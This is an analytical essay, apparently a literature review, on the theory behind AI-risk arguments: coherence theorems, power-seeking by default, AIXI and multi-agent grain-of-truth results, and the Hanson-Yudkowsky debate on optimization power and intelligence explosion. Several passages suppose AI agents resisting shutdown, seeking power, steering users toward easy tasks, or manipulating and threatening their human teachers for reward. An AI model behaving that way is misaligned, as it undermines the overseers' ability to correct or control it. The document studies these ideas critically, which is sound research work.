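The presence of rivals can reverse the subgoal of keeping one's goals unchanged. If other agents can inspect a machine's goals, it may have reason to change them, for example by making promise-keeping a final goal so that others will trust it in a deal. Omohundro credited Carl Shulman with another case, in which a machine gives itself a desire for revenge and lets its enemies see it, to deter them from attacking. In both cases, the machine gives up part of its present goal to influence another agent's choice.

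### Do capable agents have to be coherent?

Much of the later criticism attacked the argument from money pumps to utility maximization. People in AI safety often call the results behind it "coherence theorems", which suggests that mathematics alone proves that capable agents are utility maximizers. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, denies that any theorem shows this. Thornley quotes one version of the claim, that any system either "acts like an expected utility maximizer" or wastes resources. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved what follows if an agent satisfies their axioms, but they did not prove that a capable agent will satisfy them. Money-pump arguments conclude that it will, but they rely on assumptions that "might well be false".

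He considers completeness the weakest axiom. Suppose an agent can't compare a job in Paris with a job in Rome. A small pay rise in either city would not settle the matter, so the agent is not indifferent between them. The agent has the Paris job and agrees to swap it for the one in Rome, since it does not prefer Paris. Then it agrees to swap Rome for the same Paris job at $100 less, since it does not prefer Rome either, and ends up worse off than when it started.

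The agent can escape the money pump by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the better-paid Paris job, it refuses the worse-paid one and stays in Rome. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) report in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that the philosopher Petersen has formalized such a rule, which lets an agent have incomplete preferences and still be safe from money pumps.

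Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness still succeeds if the aim is to model what an agent does, whatever goes on inside it. This view has some merit, since an observer who saw the agent in Rome refuse the worse-paid job in Paris would say that it prefers Rome to that job. But an agent that had started in Rome would not have turned anything down before, and it might accept the same offer. To predict its choices, the observer would need to know its history as well as a ranking of jobs. Thornley seems right that incomplete preferences need not leave an agent worse off, so being capable does not guarantee that an agent has a utility function.

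Bales also objects to the argument for continuity, an axiom for which he finds no true money pump. An agent that violates it might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of disaster, and also a penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk. This may look odd, but the agent gets a lower risk of disaster for its penny, so it has not suffered a guaranteed loss.

His more interesting objection is that a capable agent might not bother to remove every weakness. Many company boards face fierce competition and still decide by majority vote, which can favor X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X even when each of three directors has consistent preferences. An inconsistency that nobody exploits does no harm, and consistency does not protect an agent from lies or threats. An AI might gain more from studying the stock market than from removing its remaining inconsistencies.

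Even a machine that designs its own successor, as in Omohundro's story, may be reluctant to correct circular preferences. Suppose one of those preferences is for C over A. To break the circle, the machine might have to build a successor that prefers A to C. The successor would then pay to exchange C for A, which the first machine would regard as paying to make things worse.

The best reply to Bales, which he largely supplies himself, is that capable machines may only come close to maximizing expected utility, and mainly in situations where others could exploit them. For many purposes that would be enough. For example, a chess robot with slightly inconsistent preferences about openings could still resist being switched off.

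### What does a utility function predict?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a different problem in 2018, which Bales also raises. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues summarize it, almost any behavior fits some utility function, even that of an "agent" that does nothing. For example, a rock perfectly maximizes a utility function that gives 1 to lying still and 0 to everything else. The agent in the money pump could also be a maximizer if it likes variety and happily pays $1 for each change. So if we know only that an AI will maximize expected utility, we can't predict anything about what it will do.

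Defenders can reply that people build AI systems to win games, earn money or finish software, not to lie still. These are goals about how the world turns out, and staying in operation and having resources usually help to achieve them. Bales suggests that studying present training methods might show which utility functions are realistic. The defenders' reply seems to me enough to justify the worry, but the worry then depends on evidence about what companies train machines to do, and very little on the axioms.

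Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question the design lesson people drew from the argument, that every advanced AI will maximize a utility function and so can be made safe only by getting that function right. They argue that engineers have other options, because rationality doesn't require consistency across every situation, and for many utility functions no computer could achieve it in a reasonable time. In their view, most existing AI systems are best thought of as tools. A route planner, for example, does a limited amount of computing, gives an answer and stops. It has no preference about being switched off, because it has no representation of itself or of the switch.

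General-purpose assistants are a harder case because they work in many settings and may know a lot about themselves and their users. Suppose an assistant gets 10 points for an easy task and 4 for a hard one, and maximizes its total. It has a reason to talk its user into asking for easy tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose giving it incomplete preferences instead. It would rank outcomes within each task as usual, but it would not compare a day of easy tasks with a day of hard ones, so it would have no steady reason to push for either. This proposal builds on Thornley's later work, which uses incomplete preferences to make an agent that does not resist shutdown.

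A safe design protects people only if developers use it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that engineers do not yet know how to build incomplete preferences into large systems, and that many companies want assistants with a wide scope. They also suggest that such preferences might never be necessary if developers coordinated to keep powerful systems limited. Whether they would coordinate depends on competition and regulation, which a theory of one agent's preferences does not cover.

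### Power by default

The criticism of money pumps leaves Bostrom's argument about subgoals mostly intact. Tarsney (2025) tests that argument in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He doubts that money pumps show that advanced agents are utility maximizers, so he takes this as an assumption and asks what follows if we know nothing about the agents' goals.

Tarsney treats power as the range of results an agent can bring about, including results it can only make more or less probable. He represents ignorance about an agent's goals by drawing its utility function at random, without favoring any outcome. Suppose one door leads to a choice between red and blue, and another to a choice between red, blue and green. An agent whose favorite is green takes the second door. Any other agent can get its favorite through either door, so it can toss a coin. If each color is equally likely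 to be the favorite, the agent takes the second door two-thirds of the time, so in this modest sense agents seek power by default.

A stronger result holds when one position improves on another in every direction, as extra money or computing power might. Almost every agent then prefers the better position and will accept at least a small risk to reach it. Tarsney acknowledges that the proofs are fairly elementary and that real choices rarely meet this condition, since taking one opportunity usually means giving up another.

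He also proves that these comparisons can't cover every case. For example, an agent might face four possible outcomes. In one position, it can rule out any one of them and leave the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise any one of them to a 50% chance, with the rest sharing the remainder equally. An agent that dreads one outcome and is content with the others does better in the first position, where it is certain to be content, than in the second, where it has a five-in-six chance of being content. An agent that cares about only one outcome has a one-in-three chance of getting it in the first position and a one-in-two chance in the second. So we can't say which position an agent will choose without knowing something about what it wants.

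The prediction is much firmer when an agent has a good chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome it likes. No other position could give it more utility, so most agents would take large risks to get there unless they already expected to do well without it. At present, even the most powerful individuals can't hope for absolute power, and trying to get it is dangerous. Tarsney thinks that in a world like this, the usefulness of power may be a relatively poor guide to what AI agents will do. The argument therefore predicts most in the situation that the single-agent picture describes, but it gives no reason to expect that situation.

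Seeking power is also different from taking it away from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and none has less because the others have it too. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not give way. Tarsney leaves open when an agent that seeks power would also have reason to disempower others, and the answer depends on what the others want and how they respond.

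## Where do other people and institutions appear in AIXI?

Expected-utility theory describes how an agent should choose once it has a probability for each outcome, but not where those probabilities come from. Marcus Hutter gave an answer in 2000 with AIXI, an ideal agent that starts out knowing almost nothing about its world and learns to collect as much reward as possible. No computer could run AIXI exactly, so people mostly study it as a definition of perfect intelligence.

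### The equation

*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) describes an agent that interacts with an environment in cycles. In cycle *k* the agent takes an action aₖ, such as moving a limb. The environment then returns an observation oₖ, such as a camera image, and a reward rₖ, which is a number. In chess, the reward might be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. The agent lives for *m* cycles.

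Hutter writes the rule for choosing an action in one line, but it is easier to read in two:

w = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), summed over every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ

aₖ = arg max Σ max Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) · w

The top line gives a weight to each possible history. *U* is a universal computer, which can run any program, and each program *q* is a complete hypothesis about the environment. Given the agent's actions, the program outputs the observations and rewards that follow. The sum covers every program that reproduces the history, including what the agent has already seen. Each extra bit in a program's length, ℓ(q), halves the program's weight, so a 20-bit program counts for 1,024 times as much as a 30-bit one. This is a form of Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the facts.

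The bottom line of the formula describes the planning. Each "max" picks the best action for one cycle, and each Σ after it averages over everything the environment might return. They alternate because the agent will see the result of one action before it chooses the next. The "arg" at the front means that the formula gives the best action itself instead of the reward it would bring.

Programmers have built rough approximations of AIXI. According to Hutter, one learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without anyone telling it the rules.

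### A measure of intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, used the same ingredients to define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum runs over all computable environments that keep total reward within that scale. An agent's intelligence is therefore its expected total reward summed across these environments, with simpler ones given more weight.

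Suppose there were only two environments, one with a 3-bit description and a weight of 1/8, the other with a 5-bit description and a weight of 1/32. A generalist that earns 0.6 in each environment scores about 0.094, while a specialist that earns 1 in the complex environment and nothing in the simple one scores about 0.031. Legg and Hutter give the chess computer Deep Blue a very low score for this reason. AIXI gets the highest possible score because they derived the measure from it.

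The choice of weights is open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor used to justify them.

### Society as part of the program

The equation represents only an agent and an environment, so every other person, firm and state is part of the environment. Legg and Hutter make this point in passing when they discuss a psychologist's definition of intelligence as the ability to survive and advance in a culture. "Naturally," they write, "culture is a part of the agent's environment."

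In one of their examples, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" He hands over the note after a "yes" and keeps it after a "no". By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player says "yes", but this time the questioner pulls out a gun and shoots. The example is about how an intelligent choice can turn out badly, but it also shows how this framework reduces a person to a rule that links answers to outcomes. The questioner has no reward of his own in the formula, and we never learn why he shoots.

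AIXI treats institutions the same way. Suppose it runs a market stall, and only two programs fit everything it has seen. In one, 20 bits long, nobody checks the scales. In the other, 23 bits long, an inspector fines any stall that gives short weight. AIXI considers the shorter program eight times as likely, so it gives the inspector a one-in-nine chance of existing. If cheating gains 1 unit of reward without an inspector and loses 5 with one, the average gain is a third of a unit, and AIXI cheats. If cheating loses 10 with an inspector, the average loss is two-ninths of a unit, and AIXI stays honest. The law matters here only through its effect on the reward, so a hailstorm that struck dishonest stalls with the same probability and caused the same loss would also keep AIXI honest.

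Other people and institutions can still react to the agent, because each program takes the agent's actions as input. A program can describe customers who stop coming after a bad purchase, or a parliament that passes a new law after a scandal, and AIXI could in principle predict both. But the formula includes no one else's reward. It ranks actions by the reward they bring the agent, and doesn't measure whether the customers are better off unless someone designs the reward to depend on their welfare.

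The formula also doesn't specify what kind of thing the agent is. Legg and Hutter allow it to be a human pushing buttons on a keyboard, and they say their measure applies to any system that exchanges information in pursuit of goals. The agent could therefore be a firm as well as a machine, and readers who picture a single machine are adding that detail themselves.

### Two AIXIs in one world

AIXI predicts well when the true environment is one of its hypotheses. The program describing that environment then has some weight from the start, programs that make wrong predictions drop out, and AIXI's forecasts converge on the truth. The environment can change over time, and it can contain other agents who are learning, as Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*.

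The guarantee fails when the other agent is another AIXI. All of AIXI's hypotheses are programs, and no program can do what AIXI does, so none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains another AIXI. Two AIXIs might still predict each other fairly well, but no theorem guarantees it.

Game theorists call the missing condition a "grain of truth", meaning that each player gives some probability to the strategies the others are actually using. The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that if players repeat a game forever, meet this condition and choose the best reply to their beliefs, they end up close to a Nash equilibrium. This is a set of strategies in which nobody can gain by changing only their own.

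It is hard to find a list of strategies that includes the best replies to itself. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, illustrate this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player considers only strategies of the form "cooperate until round *t* or until the other defects, then defect forever". The best reply to any mixture of these has the same form, so each player's list contains the other's actual strategy. If the players also consider tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, the best reply may no longer be on the list. Adding that reply changes the other player's beliefs and therefore their best reply, which may be missing too.

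Simulation does not help, because a program can't predict another by running it if the other is trying to do the same, as Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano explain in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). Even a perfect prediction method would run into a version of the liar's paradox, because a program could look up the prediction of its own output and then output the opposite.

They avoid the paradox with an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. A program can ask it whether a given program will output 1 with a probability above, say, one half, even if that program uses the same oracle. When the true probability is exactly one half, the oracle may answer at random. The contrary program then gets yes or no with equal probability, does the opposite, and outputs 1 exactly half the time, so there is no contradiction.

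Leike and colleagues used such oracles to build a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and also the best responses of agents who reason about the whole class. An AIXI-like agent in this class can therefore consider hypotheses in which its environment contains other agents as capable as itself. The oracle is not computable, but a program can approximate it more and more closely, though it cannot tell how close its current approximation is.

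Each agent reasons about a "subjective environment", which combines the shared environment with every other agent's strategy. With five agents, this gives five ordinary single-agent problems. So AIXI's mathematics can describe many agents at once, provided that someone writes down all five problems and checks whether the solutions are consistent with each other.

An agent can play badly even when the truth is among its hypotheses. In matching pennies, two players each show a side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. Leike and colleagues describe two players who don't know which game they are in. The matcher repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other always shows heads, so the matcher wins two-thirds of the time. Either could win every round by changing strategy, but their initial weights make them nearly certain that they would lose all future reward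 if they did, so neither tries it and learns otherwise. This can't happen if both use Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random in proportion to its current probability, acts on it for a while and then picks again. Such agents explore enough to approach a Nash equilibrium. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) returns to the problem for both known and unknown games, and constructs an agent with consistent beliefs about its own future behavior.

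Meulemans and colleagues, who include Hutter, changed the model itself. AIXI's agent stands outside the world it predicts, whereas their embedded agents treat themselves as part of the world and predict their own actions along with everything else. This matters most among similar agents. An embedded agent that plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy can treat its own choice as evidence of what the copy will do, and so cooperate. An agent that treats its choice as independent of the copy's will defect. The simplicity weights favor treating the choices as linked, because a world with two similar agents has a shorter description than a world with two different ones. Meulemans and colleagues mention AI systems built from the same base model as a real case of such similarity.

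The construction uses a new type of oracle that requires all the agents to start with the same weights and to plan only a limited number of steps ahead. Although these agents can now reason about each other as agents, a court or a company is still only a source of observations and rewards to them.

### Markov decision processes and Markov games

Practical AI research uses simpler models than AIXI. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that these models share a mistake. Solipsism is the view that only one's own mind exists, and they find three "solipsistic" assumptions in the way researchers build AI, citing Legg and Hutter's paper among their examples:

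- The environment produces its data without regard to the agent's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions.
- Conditions after release match conditions in training.
- Other agents are part of the surroundings, to predict and exploit, instead of strategic actors who respond and change the situation.

The usual model of a decision problem is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, a reward, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The probabilities and rewards are fixed. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that a game theorist would see this as a one-player game in which chance makes all the other moves.

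A Markov game has several players, each with their own actions and rewards, and the next state depends on what all of them do. The agent in a decision process has to find the best policy, but in a Markov game each player's best policy depends on the policies of the others. Theorists therefore look for equilibria, and there may be several, some much worse for everybody than others.

Trivedi and colleagues illustrate the difference with an imaginary Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027. Three competing AI reservation systems learn to make phantom bookings to secure more tables for their own users. The restaurants' AI systems respond by overbooking, and pricing programs raise prices to match the apparent demand. Each system does exactly what its makers asked, but fully booked restaurants have empty tables and hundreds of people can't get dinner.

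They call the underlying problem self-undermining optimization. A reservation system might learn from old records that restaurants release cancelled tables at five o'clock, and book them then. The more tables it books this way, the more reason restaurants have to change the time. A policy that looks better on past data can then do worse in use.

The criticism fits much of current practice, such as training on a fixed collection of text and testing on fixed benchmarks, but it fits AIXI less well. AIXI treats other agents as part of the environment, but that environment can respond to everything the agent has done, and its future behavior need not resemble its past behavior. Even a Markov decision process can include a customer who holds a grudge, if the description of the state includes the grudge.

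### Would a better predictor solve the problem?

The obvious reply to Trivedi and colleagues, which they discuss at length, is that other agents' responses are one more thing to predict. A sufficiently capable system would foresee that restaurants will change the time, and plan for it.

This reply works for some of their own examples. In one, radiologists who rely on AI lose the skill to read scans unaided, so they miss the errors that the AI misses. The doctors respond to the AI, but they aren't trying to outguess it. A good forecaster could learn from earlier cases, such as pilots whose flying skills declined with autopilot, and a hospital could schedule regular practice without the AI.

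Prediction is harder when the others are predicting too. Trivedi and colleagues point to financial markets, where decades of increasingly sophisticated modeling have not produced reliable long-range forecasts, because people trade on any forecast they trust and so change the prices. An agent can also model opponents who are modeling it, but it has to stop at some level and treat someone as fixed. The grain of truth results show that this regress has a consistent solution in theory, but they rely on oracles that nobody can build, so they are little help with a real booking system. The single-agent picture assumes a system far more capable than everyone around it, which would have less of a problem because it could predict others who could not predict it.

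Trivedi and colleagues also argue that even perfect prediction would not be enough, because people in an open society must be able to contest decisions that affect them. This is a good reason not to hand decisions to such a system, but a weaker reason to expect the system to fail, since a machine that could overpower any opposition would not need anyone's consent.

The restaurant example suggests a simpler objection, which holds even if prediction is perfect and nobody has unusual power. Suppose 300 diners want 240 tables, and each of three systems serves 100 of them. A system can make one request for each diner or two under different names, and restaurants fill their tables by picking requests at random. The table below gives the share of a system's own diners who are seated.

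| What the other two systems do | It books once per diner | It books twice per diner |
|---|---|---|
| Both book once | 80% | 84% |
| One books twice | 60% | 73% |
| Both book twice | 48% | 64% |

A system serves its users better by booking twice, whatever the others do. If all three do so, only 192 people eat instead of 240, and 48 tables stand empty. Perfect foresight doesn't help, because booking twice is still each system's best reply when it can read the entire payoff table and predict the others correctly. A deposit on each booking might solve the problem by making the second booking cost more than it is worth, but one reservation system can't impose deposits on its rivals.

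The same is true of the theorems about AIXI-like agents. They show that suitable agents will approach a Nash equilibrium, and booking twice is a Nash equilibrium. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma that Leike and colleagues describe, two agents with very accurate beliefs about each other may cooperate forever or end up defecting forever.

### Did AIXI shape the early arguments about danger?

AIXI came too late to be the source of the single-agent picture. Hutter introduced it four decades after Wiener wrote about the bottle factory and two years after Yudkowsky finished his first notes on self-improving AI. Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments about self-protection and resources did not depend on AIXI.

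The theory could still have strengthened a picture that people already had. Hutter reports that the Legg–Hutter measure won an award from the Singularity Institute, so the people most worried about AI knew the theory and evidently thought well of it. Hutter also co-wrote the field's 2018 literature review.

Hutter's 2012 article shows how easily the worry can be stated in terms of AIXI. He imagines a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain "let loose in our society", rewarded partly for the state of its battery and body and partly by human teachers. He expects it would probably improve itself, and copy itself if copies were useful. It might manipulate or threaten a teacher to get more reward, which makes sense for an agent whose teacher is part of the environment. He asks whether such a machine would be benign or would "kill or enslave humans". Hutter adds to Omohundro's earlier conclusions the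 hope that such questions have exact mathematical answers, though he admits that many are "essentially unexplored".

The last of the eleven topics on his list is how one AIXI would interact with another. MIRI, as the Singularity Institute was later called, took up that question. Taylor and Fallenstein both worked there when they wrote about the grain of truth with Leike, and MIRI had published *Reflective Oracles* the year before as a foundation for game theory. Working through AIXI's mathematics led these researchers, at least, to consider several agents, but not firms or governments, since the other agents in their papers are ideal reasoners much like the first.

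AIXI therefore seems to have expressed the single-agent picture more than it shaped it, though it gave later researchers an exact way to describe one agent facing everything else. A stronger case for its influence would need an example of someone who dropped a question about markets or states because it did not fit the formula, and neither Hutter's article nor the MIRI papers contain one.

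## Could a market or a firm have optimization power too?

Hutter's formula starts with an agent and treats everything else as its environment. Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power is the probability of getting an outcome at least as good by chance, so it doesn't require the optimizer to be a machine or have a mind. Yudkowsky applied the idea to evolution and, in passing, to whole economies, but he usually wrote about a single machine because he predicted that such a machine could improve itself.

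### Counting the outcomes

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts with a set of possible outcomes and a preference ordering, which ranks them from best to worst. To score an outcome, count all the outcomes that rank at least as high, including the outcome itself, and divide by the number of possible outcomes. Then take minus the logarithm to base two:

optimization power = −log₂(outcomes that rank at least as high ÷ all outcomes)

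Optimization power is measured in bits, and each extra bit means the target was half as large. Hitting a one-in-a-million outcome takes about 20 bits. The measure needs only a ranking of outcomes, not a utility function.

Suppose a town has ten jobs and ten workers with different skills. With one worker in each job, there are 3,628,800 possible assignments. If we rank them by the total value of the work, without ties, finding the best assignment takes about 21.8 bits of optimization power, and finding one at least as good as the hundredth best takes about 15.1.

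A planner with a computer could find the best assignment by comparing all of them. The town could also let employers bid for workers. Each employer needs to know only what each worker would be worth to it. It bids for the worker who offers the most value after wages, and reconsiders when a rival outbids it. If employers bid honestly and raise their offers in small enough steps, economists can prove that the bidding ends in the assignment with the highest total value. Nobody has to list all 3,628,800 assignments, but the result scores the same 21.8 bits as the planner's.

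The score depends on whose ranking we use. The best assignment for the employers might put the town's most capable worker in a tannery that pollutes the river. If people downstream prefer two million of the other assignments, the same outcome scores less than one bit by their ranking. A market can therefore score very high by the employers' ranking while producing an outcome that some of the people it affects never wanted.

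### Time, energy and the list of outcomes

The measure ignores the time and computation needed to reach an outcome. In the comments on Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008), Tim Tyler objected that the "best" method is then usually exhaustive search, or trying everything. A computer can easily do this for ten workers. For twenty, there are about 2.4 quintillion assignments, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need 77 years but still score the full 61 bits.

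Yudkowsky distinguished power from intelligence in a reply to another commenter. He described optimization power as the ability to shape the world, and intelligence as the efficient use of time, computing, senses and limbs to do so. Someone who loses their limbs therefore becomes less powerful but no less intelligent.

A different reply came up in the discussion of *How to measure optimisation power*, a forum post on making the idea rigorous. If the score applies to a whole system, including its hardware and power supply, it already takes time limits into account. A machine that somebody will smash in a year, and that spends the year on an exhaustive search it can't finish, achieves nothing and scores zero. Tyler pointed out that a ten-minute search and a ten-year search then get different scores, so the limits have to be stated somewhere. He was right, but his point calls for more detail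 and does little to weaken the idea.

Once the score covers hardware and electricity, it is hard to know what else to include. One commenter on *Optimization* imagined two computers with identical software, locked underground on the Moon, only one of which has enough energy to get out. He wondered whether the energy counts as part of the optimization process, and how much of the universe one has to include. He also pointed out that a person with a workshop, a junkyard and the internet might build a motor vehicle, while the same person on a desert island might build only a litter. Counting resources answers the objection about exhaustive search, but it also means the score measures people, tools and suppliers together, which is much closer to measuring a firm than a brain.

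Shane Legg, co-author of the universal measure of intelligence, raised a second problem, which is that the number of bits doesn't reflect how hard a target is to find. A tiny target in a gigantic space is trivial to find if the space slopes smoothly toward it, as a ball finds the bottom of a bowl, while a larger target in a smaller space can be nearly impossible to find if the slopes lead elsewhere.

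The score also changes with the list of outcomes. Suppose we also count assignments that give several workers the same job and leave other jobs empty. There are now ten billion assignments. If all the new ones are worse than the old best, finding that best assignment scores 33.2 bits instead of 21.8, even though the town has done nothing differently.

When a reader raised a similar point, a reply under *Measuring Optimization Power* said that the measure only counts outcomes, not how hard they are for a particular searcher to find. This is a fair defense of the definition, but it means that bits don't measure difficulty. They don't measure benefit either. *How to measure optimisation power* mentions a solution that is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better, which would be nothing to fear. Others replied that such a problem just leaves little room for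 improvement.

These objections make it impossible to say how many bits of optimization power a carmaker has, or whether it has more than a government. Yudkowsky accepted that nobody could calculate exact figures for most real problems. He treated the measure as an ideal that practical methods approximate, much as people treat expected utility. We can still use it to ask what kinds of things might count as optimizers, and Yudkowsky drew that category broadly.

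### Evolution, power plants and companies

Yudkowsky's *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* (2008) treats intelligence and natural selection as two special cases of optimization. Randomly shuffling car parts or DNA would almost certainly not produce a car that can carry you to work or a cat. Human designers produced working cars, and natural selection produced cats without foresight or a mind. Neither designers nor natural selection have a consistent utility function, so calling them optimizers is an approximation, as he acknowledged.

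Yudkowsky used the phrase "optimization process" partly to leave room for markets and firms. In the comments on *Optimization*, he explained that a nuclear power plant takes more than one person or one crew: "it takes an economy and a history of science". Five years later, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) used "agency" instead of "agent" to include well-coordinated groups. Its examples of rational agencies are individuals, firms, machine intelligences and well-coordinated populations of machine intelligences.

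The economist Robin Hanson worried that the idea of optimization power was too broad, because any behavior could be described as optimizing some set of preferences. A rock, for example, could be said to perfectly maximize lying still. Yudkowsky replied that we should call something an optimizer only if our beliefs about its preferences let us predict what it will do. *Measuring Optimization Power* adds that there must be no simpler description of its behavior. For example, if we can say that a coin always lands heads, we gain nothing by supposing that it wants to.

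Many firms pass this test. Anyone who knows that an airline seeks profit can predict that it will raise fares before a holiday, without knowing which manager will propose it. But a firm can fail the test on a particular question. Yudkowsky noted that if one gene variant beats a second, the second beats a third and the third beats the first, evolution is not optimizing anything as it cycles through them. The same must be true of a board whose majority votes form a cycle, even if the firm is very good at cutting costs.

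The results for markets are just as mixed. Bidding for workers easily qualifies as having optimization power, but the bank run described earlier does not. Nearly all the depositors would rank the failure of a sound bank near the bottom of the possible outcomes, so by their ranking the panic has almost none. The concept can apply to institutions that pursue a goal, but it is little help with harm that no person or institution was aiming for.

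### Are corporations already superintelligences?

If optimization power were the same as intelligence, a firm would clearly have it, since several companies can build an airliner and no individual can. Hanson commented under *Measuring Optimization Power* that it was not yet clear how the idea differed from wealth and power, which also let people reach unlikely goals. Yudkowsky replied that he defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", not as bits of raw power in any one area. For example, a beaver builds dams and a bee builds hives, but a human engineer can study both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure.

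A large corporation also works in many domains, so the argument depends on efficiency. Yudkowsky thought human groups were very inefficient. His best example is a chess game that Garry Kasparov played over the internet in 1999 against a team called the World. More than 50,000 people took part at least once, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put so much effort into a game.

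The example supports both sides. The team lost to one man, Kasparov, but by Yudkowsky's account it played far better than its best individual members could have. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's public discussions, and admitted that this substantially weakened the evidence.

His explanation, which resembles Solomonoff's point about slow speech, is more convincing than the example. A player who understood a position had to explain it in words, and the other players had to work it out again for themselves. Companies and universities have the same problem and must also spend years training each new person. A group of machines might copy a skill as easily as a file.

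Yudkowsky also had the impression that a startup of ten people is often about as innovative as a corporation of ten thousand. He wondered whether an organization has room for only one to five "heroes", with everyone else sensing that the important roles are taken. He conceded that this mechanism was not overwhelmingly plausible and added, "This kind of sociology is not really my field." The remark is revealing because the paper depends on how well groups of people can compete with a machine. His evidence for the claim is mostly impressions.

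Corporations can do things no individual could, and many would do well by Good's standard, which is comparison with a single person. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is harder to meet because it covers practically every field, and a publisher with a thousand employees doesn't write better novels than the best novelist. But an inefficient optimizer can still be dangerous, since a company that wastes nine-tenths of its staff's talent may still be capable of ruining a river.

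### Rewriting the part that optimizes

Evolution, firms and economies all qualified as optimizers, but Yudkowsky concentrated on a single machine. *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* explains why by distinguishing an optimizer from the things it produces. Natural selection produces cats, for example, but they do not redesign it. There are rare exceptions, such as sex, which changed how selection works by mixing the genes of two parents. Yudkowsky thought these exceptions so powerful that they mark the great periods in the history of life.

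Humans are in much the same position as the cats. They have invented writing and science, which help them think, but they have not changed the brain itself. The first person to discover Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising beliefs in response to evidence, did not always follow it as a result. Yudkowsky called the brain a "protected" level because it produces these inventions but is barely affected by them.

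A firm can change its managers, its computers and its rules, but it can't redesign its employees' brains. An AI that could rewrite its own code would not have this limit. If it found a better way to store memories, it could use that method when looking for the next improvement.

Compound interest illustrates the difference. A $100 bond at 5% pays $250 over fifty years if the owner spends the interest each year. An owner who reinvests it at the same rate ends up with about $1,147. Reinvestment changes progress from a function of time alone, y = f(t), to a process whose speed depends on how much progress has already been made, dy/dt = f(y).

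Yudkowsky applied the idea to the chipmaker Intel in a debate with Hanson, which took place mostly on their blog in 2008 and was published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" means a very sudden growth in an AI's abilities. At the time, the power of computer chips was doubling about every eighteen months. Yudkowsky guessed that the doubling time would change to nineteen months if Intel's engineers had to use computers ten years out of date, or to seventeen if they received some from ten years in the future.

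Then he imagined that the engineers were themselves software running on Intel's chips. Chips six doublings better would make them think and work 64 times as fast, so they would also design the next chips 64 times as fast. He didn't consider this realistic, and he admitted that he had never worked at Intel. The scenario illustrates how much more a designer might gain from running on computers than from using them.

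A system's ability to rewrite itself does not guarantee an intelligence explosion. A compiler, which turns a programmer's code into instructions for a machine, can make itself run faster by processing its own code, but repeating the process brings no further gain. Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI either to stall in this way or to take off, with little chance of anything in between.

None of this limits the number of AIs. A thousand AIs could all rewrite themselves, and the 2013 paper describes "an AI or AI population" doing so. To get from self-improvement to a single AI, Yudkowsky also had to claim that the improvements would stay with whoever made them.

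### Would the gains stay in one place?

Hanson attacked that claim with the example of an imaginary company, UberTool, that makes tools for improving its own tools, keeps the best ones secret and plans to emerge when it can dominate most industries. He thought the closest real case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team invented the computer mouse and publicly demonstrated video conferencing and hypertext in 1968. Engelbart had planned for computer tools to help people make better tools, but his team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and did not come to dominate any industry. In Hanson's view, this was because useful tools require thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of makers and users.

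Yudkowsky agreed that UberTool would fail. If a firm creates only 1% of the progress it uses and gets the rest from outside, where its rivals get it too, making its own researchers 50% more productive speeds it up by only half a percent. But he expected that an AI could do more and more of the work itself, until it hardly needed the outside world.

Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about whether AIs could trade what they learned. Yudkowsky pointed out that programmers in 2008 did not buy ready-made knowledge for their AI systems, because every system represented the world in its own way and it was easier to let each one learn from raw data. Hanson expected common standards to develop, as they had in other industries, and thought most progress would come from accumulating content that many systems could share. He thought one project would need a long run of deep insights about design to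 get far ahead. Even twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it only a millionfold, which he considered nowhere near enough.

The 2013 paper describes two extreme possibilities, with many others between them.

| | Growth in one place | Growth across an economy |
|---|---|---|
| Designs | Too different to exchange improvements | Similar enough to exchange them freely |
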